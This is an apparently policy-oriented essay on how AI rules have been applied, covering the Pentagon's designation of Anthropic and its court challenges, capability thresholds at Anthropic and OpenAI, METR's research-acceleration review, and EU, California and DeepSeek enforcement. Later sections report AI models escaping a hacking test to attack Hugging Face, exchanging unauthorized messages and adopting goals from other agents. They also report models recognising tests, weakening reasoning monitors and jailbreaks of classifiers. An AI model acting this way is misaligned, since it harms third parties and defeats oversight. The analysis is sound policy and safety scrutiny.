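American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon worked under those restrictions for two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*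 (2026).

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

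Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

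Hegseth used two laws with similar wording. One is part of the 2018 act behind the DeepSeek order, but it lets the head of a single agency act without a recommendation from the supply-chain council.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 (the 2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
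| Court that reviewed the designation | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

### The August ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. She saw no connection between such acts and a company openly insisting on its contract terms.

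Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to deploy it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so only the Pentagon's lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

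Lin also found procedural failures. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered, but Hegseth's letters to six committees contained no such explanation. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

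She also ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or keep using it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

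### The majority's reading of "manipulate"

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under the 2018 act. The act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulation whatever the company's motives. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

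Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." An agency's present version will soon be outdated, and to update it the agency has to accept whatever Anthropic has trained into the next one.

This is the majority's best point. Lin relied on the Pentagon's tests to catch an altered model, but a test can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations, and some models can recognize when they are being tested. But every leading AI company retrains its models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument, a description that applies equally to the models of Anthropic's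 competitors.

The majority therefore needed facts specific to Anthropic. It cited the refused contract term, times when Claude had declined government users' requests, and an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The last two facts look weaker in Lin's account. She found that the known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the government version. She also noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude in the operation.

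The 2018 act also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply stop doing business with the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into how each contractor used Claude.

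### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in isolation. It comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she concluded that it must also refer to deceptive, subversive acts. On her reading, the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

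Congress already had the narrower definition in section 3252 when it wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted a broader law. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older definition. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary and argues that what Congress said about the threats it had in mind supports a narrower reading.

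Henderson's concern about the consequences is more persuasive. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Any company that trains its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon is also changing what the product will do, so the majority's definition could cover nearly every AI vendor. A definition that broad doesn't explain why the Secretary named one company, and it lets the Secretary choose whom to name. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

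On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

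### Whether the Pentagon was retaliating

The two courts reviewed events from the same months but disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won a large contract. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term, so the majority concluded that it acted because of the refusal, not the campaigning.

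Lin reached the opposite result with the same kind of argument. The restrictions on Claude had also been in place for two years without trouble, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

The timing can't settle the question, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism. The breadth of the government's response is better evidence. A disagreement over contract terms explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why the federal housing regulator had to stop or why Hegseth forbade companies that sell to the military from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government later admitted that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing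 only the designation under the 2018 act, a narrower measure that is easier to defend.

### Protections under a general threshold

A company covered by a general threshold usually has more ways to protect itself than one that officials have named.

| | General threshold | Act of Congress naming a company | Designation under the 2018 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company can read the criterion in advance | No individual notice required | Before the decision, unless the Secretary finds urgency |
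| Rebuttal | It can dispute whether it meets the criterion; the EU also lets it argue that a model above the line should be exempt | A lawsuit, usually on constitutional grounds | A written response, then review by the D.C. Circuit |
| Equal treatment | Rivals that meet the criterion have the same duties | Rivals are free until Congress acts again | Rivals are free unless an official designates them |
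| Way out | Fall below the threshold, where the law allows it | Repeal, or a condition in the law such as TikTok's sale | Persuade the Secretary or a court |

Courts can add some of the missing protection. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled in favor of Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. According to Lin, the ruling means the government must normally notify a company before labeling it this way, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing. Five weeks later, the majority in the Anthropic case accepted that the Pentagon had lacked the time to do this. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation, and Hegseth rejected its response on 3 June. The majority held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless because Anthropic had since made its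 case and lost. That reasoning weakens the right to advance notice, because an official who has publicly committed to a decision is less likely to change it.

A general rule can also target one company in practice. In 2006 Maryland required private employers with at least 10,000 workers in the state to spend a set share of payroll on health care or pay the difference to the state. Only Walmart had to change its behavior. A federal appeals court struck the law down because it conflicted with federal law on employee benefits, not because it singled out Walmart. Legislators could set a compute threshold so high that only one developer had crossed it, but the next developer to cross it would have the same duties, and the first could cite the threshold in court. Officials can still enforce a general rule selectively, for example by auditing only a company that has criticized them.

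### When security can't wait

The government's main defense of naming a company is speed. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios. When the court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a war. An agency that discovers a hidden backdoor in a vendor's product should remove the product before it finishes writing criteria for every vendor.

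The Anthropic case is a poor example of this. On 9 January, seven weeks before he announced the designation, Hegseth had already issued a general rule telling the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Under that rule, the Pentagon could have turned down any company that refused the term without calling it a national security risk. The best argument for going further is that the rule might not have covered Claude inside a subcontractor's software, but the Pentagon could have required its contractors to get their suppliers to accept the same term.

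The timetable also weakens the claim of urgency. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, so waiting a week or two for Anthropic's reply would have made little difference. When the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's software in September 2017, it gave them 90 days before removal had to begin and invited the company to respond in the meantime. The department considered Kaspersky's objections before confirming the order that December.

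Letting officials name a company makes retaliation easier, because they can choose a target out of a grudge and supply a security reason afterwards. General criteria make this harder but take longer to write. A law could let officials name a company immediately in an emergency, but have the order expire unless they justify it after hearing the company's reply. The FRONTIER Act's emergency suspensions would work partly this way. The designation of Anthropic under the 2018 act has no end date.

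## What happened when the rules were applied

The Pentagon designated Anthropic only a week after threatening to do so. Most other AI rules have taken longer to affect anyone, but governments and companies have now applied enough of them to compare the results. A rule has worked if its trigger caught the right model or company, the duty followed, and someone behaved differently because of it. The change in behavior is the hardest to show, because a careful company might have taken the same precautions without a rule. Most of the few leading developers have adopted a safety framework, so there is no good group of similar companies without one.

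### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found that it performed differently from any model they had tried before, so Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

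The duty took effect immediately, and Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous answers, at first only about biological weapons. The classifiers mainly guard against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of questioning a model that reliably get past its protections. Someone trying to build a weapon would need help repeatedly over a long period, so a trick that works once is much less useful. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. This and other testing found a few that might have worked, and the company found fixes for them.

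Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second, the copying would take more than nine days, and security staff would have a good chance of noticing.

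Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept it under the older ASL-2 safeguards because its scores had improved less. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the public record offers, and it suggests that the threshold affected what Anthropic did. However, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger safeguards whether or not it had shown the model needed them, partly to practice using them. The prospect of reaching the threshold may therefore have mattered more than Opus 4's test results.

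Nobody knows whether the safeguards have prevented an attack. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare and secret, so a year without a known attack would be likely with or without classifiers.

### OpenAI's High rating becomes routine

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about a new agent that could browse the web and run code. It treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risks, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. On one set of ten hard biology questions, the agent got four right, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Ten questions are too few to settle much, and OpenAI also warned that an agent with web access may look up answers instead of working them out, which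 makes some scores misleadingly high.

NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. After that decision, OpenAI could no longer justify releasing the product by arguing that the agent was too weak to help, so it had to rely on its safeguards.

OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating. The rating was exceptional in 2025, but by August 2026 it had become normal for products that anyone could use. That month, OpenAI treated new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as High for both biology and cybersecurity, in an update that reached free and paying ChatGPT users.

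The threshold can still be working when nearly every new model is rated High, because OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a High model once it has suitable safeguards. The rating therefore affects how the company sells a model more than whether it does. But when nearly every new model is High, the rating no longer helps a regulator decide which ones need the most attention, and the safeguards matter much more than the classification.

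### Claude Mythos Preview

The most visible restriction on a release came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's framework has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so the restriction did not come from one.

According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, many people suspected at the time that the restriction was hype. The UK AI Security Institute had independent evidence that the model was unusually capable. The model was the first to complete "The Last Ones," the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

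Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing any cyber threshold in its policy. The public was therefore relying on the company's judgment, and a competitor with the same framework could have decided differently. Supporters of frameworks could still plausibly argue that years of testing for dangerous abilities had prepared Anthropic to notice this one.

### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

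OpenAI's framework does have a cybersecurity threshold. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it paused some work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it found such flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them (InfoQ, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*).

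OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and Fadilpašić (2026) reported the release a day later in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The highest threshold in OpenAI's framework therefore led to a partial pause and tighter security, then a public release with safeguards less than a month after the first warning. The framework requires a halt in development at this level but sets no minimum length for it.

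Because of the rating, OpenAI stopped work it would otherwise have continued. How much the rating protected the public depends on the safeguards, and one of them had weakened. InfoQ notes that OpenAI reported that monitors had become substantially worse at detecting problems by reading the model's written reasoning.

In November OpenAI introduced a specialized security model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and invited security teams to apply for access. This meant OpenAI checked customers as well as the model, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

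### The UK's test of Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute provided an outside check on the rating in December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a much harder simulated network, with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

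The model's success in all 12 runs is good evidence that it breaks into this particular network at least about 78 percent of the time. If its true success rate is p, its chance of succeeding 12 times in a row is p^12, which is less than 5 percent when p is below about 0.78.

GPT-5.6 Sol, whose August version OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, failed every attempt on the same network. The models rated Critical succeeded, so the results fit OpenAI's ratings. Of the cases so far, this is the best evidence that a capability threshold identified the right model.

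The test is much less informative about whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. A customer using the public version would have to get past them before attacking anything, and the institute did not measure how hard that would be. The test also had no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

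### A threshold that Anthropic met as a company

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can apply to the company even if none of its current models crosses it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The second condition is met if Anthropic either observes or expects such a doubling.

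On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Its public statements had changed quickly over the previous three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI has sped up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The speedup is at least 1.5 times |
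| 26 October | Stock-market filing | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| 2 November | First amended filing | This has already happened once; the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | The company has met the threshold |

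The September figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the others from Zinner.

The last two entries are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other concerns how fast Anthropic expects its models to improve. A law that applied only to individual models could not easily use this trigger, so the finding supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that some risks belong to a company as a whole.

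It is less clear whether a duty followed. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record its critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or models. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are misaligned. But Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

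### What METR could and could not show

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

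METR then got much more access. From August to October it examined training compute, staffing figures and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It did not try the unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

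The public version of Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a company makes about 23.6 months' worth of ordinary progress in a year, which is about 11 days' worth short of a doubling.

Nobody can measure research progress that precisely. Most of METR's team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. Brinsa adds that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Several estimates use Anthropic's internal capability index:

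| Method | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The last figure is from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A threshold of exactly 2 is well within this uncertainty, so two honest evaluators could use the same data and disagree about whether Anthropic had met it.

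METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only 20 percent without AI. METR couldn't test this directly because it had no version of Anthropic doing the same research without AI. Anthropic can be compared with its own past instead, but progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, so the comparison may exaggerate the speedup. The staff's own impressions are even less reliable. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run.

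Readers can check little of this. Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence behind the November decision. Anthropic's reason is understandable, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the problem worse. But the redactions mean only a few people can judge whether the company crossed the threshold at the right time. A government inspector could see the same evidence without publishing it.

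### The EU's first information requests

The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a partner at a firm that represents model providers in the EU, found the Office's approach very cooperative before August. The Office now expects providers to have worked out which rules cover them, prepared their documents and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

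Providers in the stricter tier got extra questions about their duties to assess risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. The Office must therefore have a working idea of which companies belong in that tier, though outsiders have had to guess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among more than 30 recipients, according to Huxiu, but the Commission did not publish the full list. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for a false, incomplete or misleading answer.

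So the trigger has worked at least well enough for the Office to send different questions to different companies. It is too early to know whether their conduct has changed. By the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 of the public training-data summaries the Act requires and counted another 20 as missing. If most of those 20 appear within a few months, enforcement will probably be part of the reason, because the duty to publish them existed before enforcement began.

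### Models that never reach the market

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI models exposed a harder legal problem. The models were taking part in a hacking test inside OpenAI when they escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Huxiu, they were for internal research and OpenAI had no plan to release them.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Its definition of a provider also depends on putting a model on the market. Huxiu argues that the duties to test models, report serious incidents and protect against theft may therefore not have applied. The Commission could perhaps have designated the models as posing systemic risk, but it is unclear what duties OpenAI would then have had for work done before any sale.

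The Commission has a reasonable answer for models that a company eventually sells. Its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and providers must notify the Commission before they release a model above the compute threshold. The Commission's arguments would be weaker for a model that stays inside the company. Recital 97 of the Act exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others, but only if they don't affect people's rights, and breaking into another company's computers could easily do so. But a recital only helps to interpret the law, so it may not override the exclusion in the definition.

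This gap includes the period when OpenAI could have prevented the attack, so a duty that begins at release would have come too late. In its report on 26 August, the company listed four kinds of misbehavior by the models, including unauthorized communication and adopting goals passed on by other agents. According to Huxiu, outside security experts found that OpenAI's staff had seen models exchanging messages in May and June and had let the training continue.

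US state laws come closer to covering this period, because a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. California and Illinois also require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the reports on individual models are due only at release. The EU could fix the problem more directly by applying the duties to secure models and report incidents from the start of training, while requiring the public documents only at release.

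### SB 53's first year

OpenAI's break-in was also an early test of California's SB 53. OpenAI plainly met the law's trigger as a large frontier developer, but it did not have to report the incident because California concluded that it did not meet the law's definition. Ziosi's list of what California still needs to improve includes getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

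The number of incidents that companies have reported is not yet public. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests but requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027. Even then, a low number could mean either that little went wrong or that the law's definition of an incident was too narrow to cover most of the problems that occurred.

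The best-known alleged violation concerns a promise in OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

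This dispute shows a weakness of making companies' frameworks binding. OpenAI's rating of the model triggered the duty, but OpenAI also wrote the sentence that defined it. A regulator can enforce a clear promise much more easily than a vague one, so SB 53 may lead companies to word their promises more cautiously. The penalty of up to $1 million is also small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt it more.

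Published frameworks are poor evidence that SB 53 changed what companies do, because the leading companies had them before the law. Better evidence would come from companies that published their first framework after the law required it, or from differences between a company's old voluntary promises and its new binding ones. The law has clearly influenced other legislators, since New York and Illinois adopted much of it.

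### Measuring the DeepSeek bans

Bans on a named vendor have the easiest trigger to apply, but their effects are hard to measure. Banning DeepSeek's app from civil servants' work devices could succeed completely without visibly reducing national downloads, because civil servants are a small share of any country's population.

The timing also makes it difficult to compare use before and after the bans. The first government bans came less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, when curiosity about the app was at its height. There was almost no period of normal use beforehand, and some of the first users would have lost interest even without a ban.

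An agency could get a much better estimate from its own network records and a comparison group. Suppose staff at a state government open DeepSeek 2,000 times in the week before a ban and 100 times in a week one month later. At similar private firms with no ban, visits fall from 2,000 to 1,200 over the same period. Without the ban, the state's visits would probably have fallen to about 1,200 too. The ban would then account for about 1,100 of the 1,900 fewer visits. Even that figure would overstate the benefit if staff had switched to using DeepSeek on their own phones or another Chinese chatbot at work.

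The evidence from South Korea is clearer, but it shows a change in the company, not in its users. DeepSeek revised its privacy terms after the regulator had pressed it to suspend downloads, so the pressure probably caused the revision. Complying also allowed the company to make its app available for download again. The American bans on government use offer no similar reward, so they can protect agencies but give the company little reason to change.

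The bans have also done little to stop businesses from using Chinese models, though that was never their direct purpose. DoorDash and Airbnb were using them in late 2026, well after the first wave of government bans. The American order covering products built on DeepSeek's models is too recent to judge. Agencies will first have to find those models in their suppliers' software, so the number of products they identify would be a useful early measure.

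### Taking Claude out of defense systems

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic had a clearer immediate effect, because defense offices had up to 180 days to remove Claude. That deadline roughly indicates how hard it is to remove a model. DoorDash thought it might need about as long to replace one of its Chinese models.

The full cost is harder to work out. It would include engineers' time, new security reviews, staff retraining and any work the replacement model does less well. Some of that spending would have happened anyway, since an office that kept Claude would still have had to test each new version. A fair estimate would compare offices that removed Claude with similar ones that had always used another company's model, because counting everything the first group spent on AI during those months would overstate the ban's cost.

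After the designation, Anthropic kept its restrictions and went to court instead of accepting the Pentagon's terms. The designation may have influenced other AI companies, which saw what happened to a supplier that refused. But the Pentagon's general rule from January already required an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. If Anthropic's competitors now accept that term, their contracts alone won't show whether the reason was the general rule or the treatment of Anthropic.
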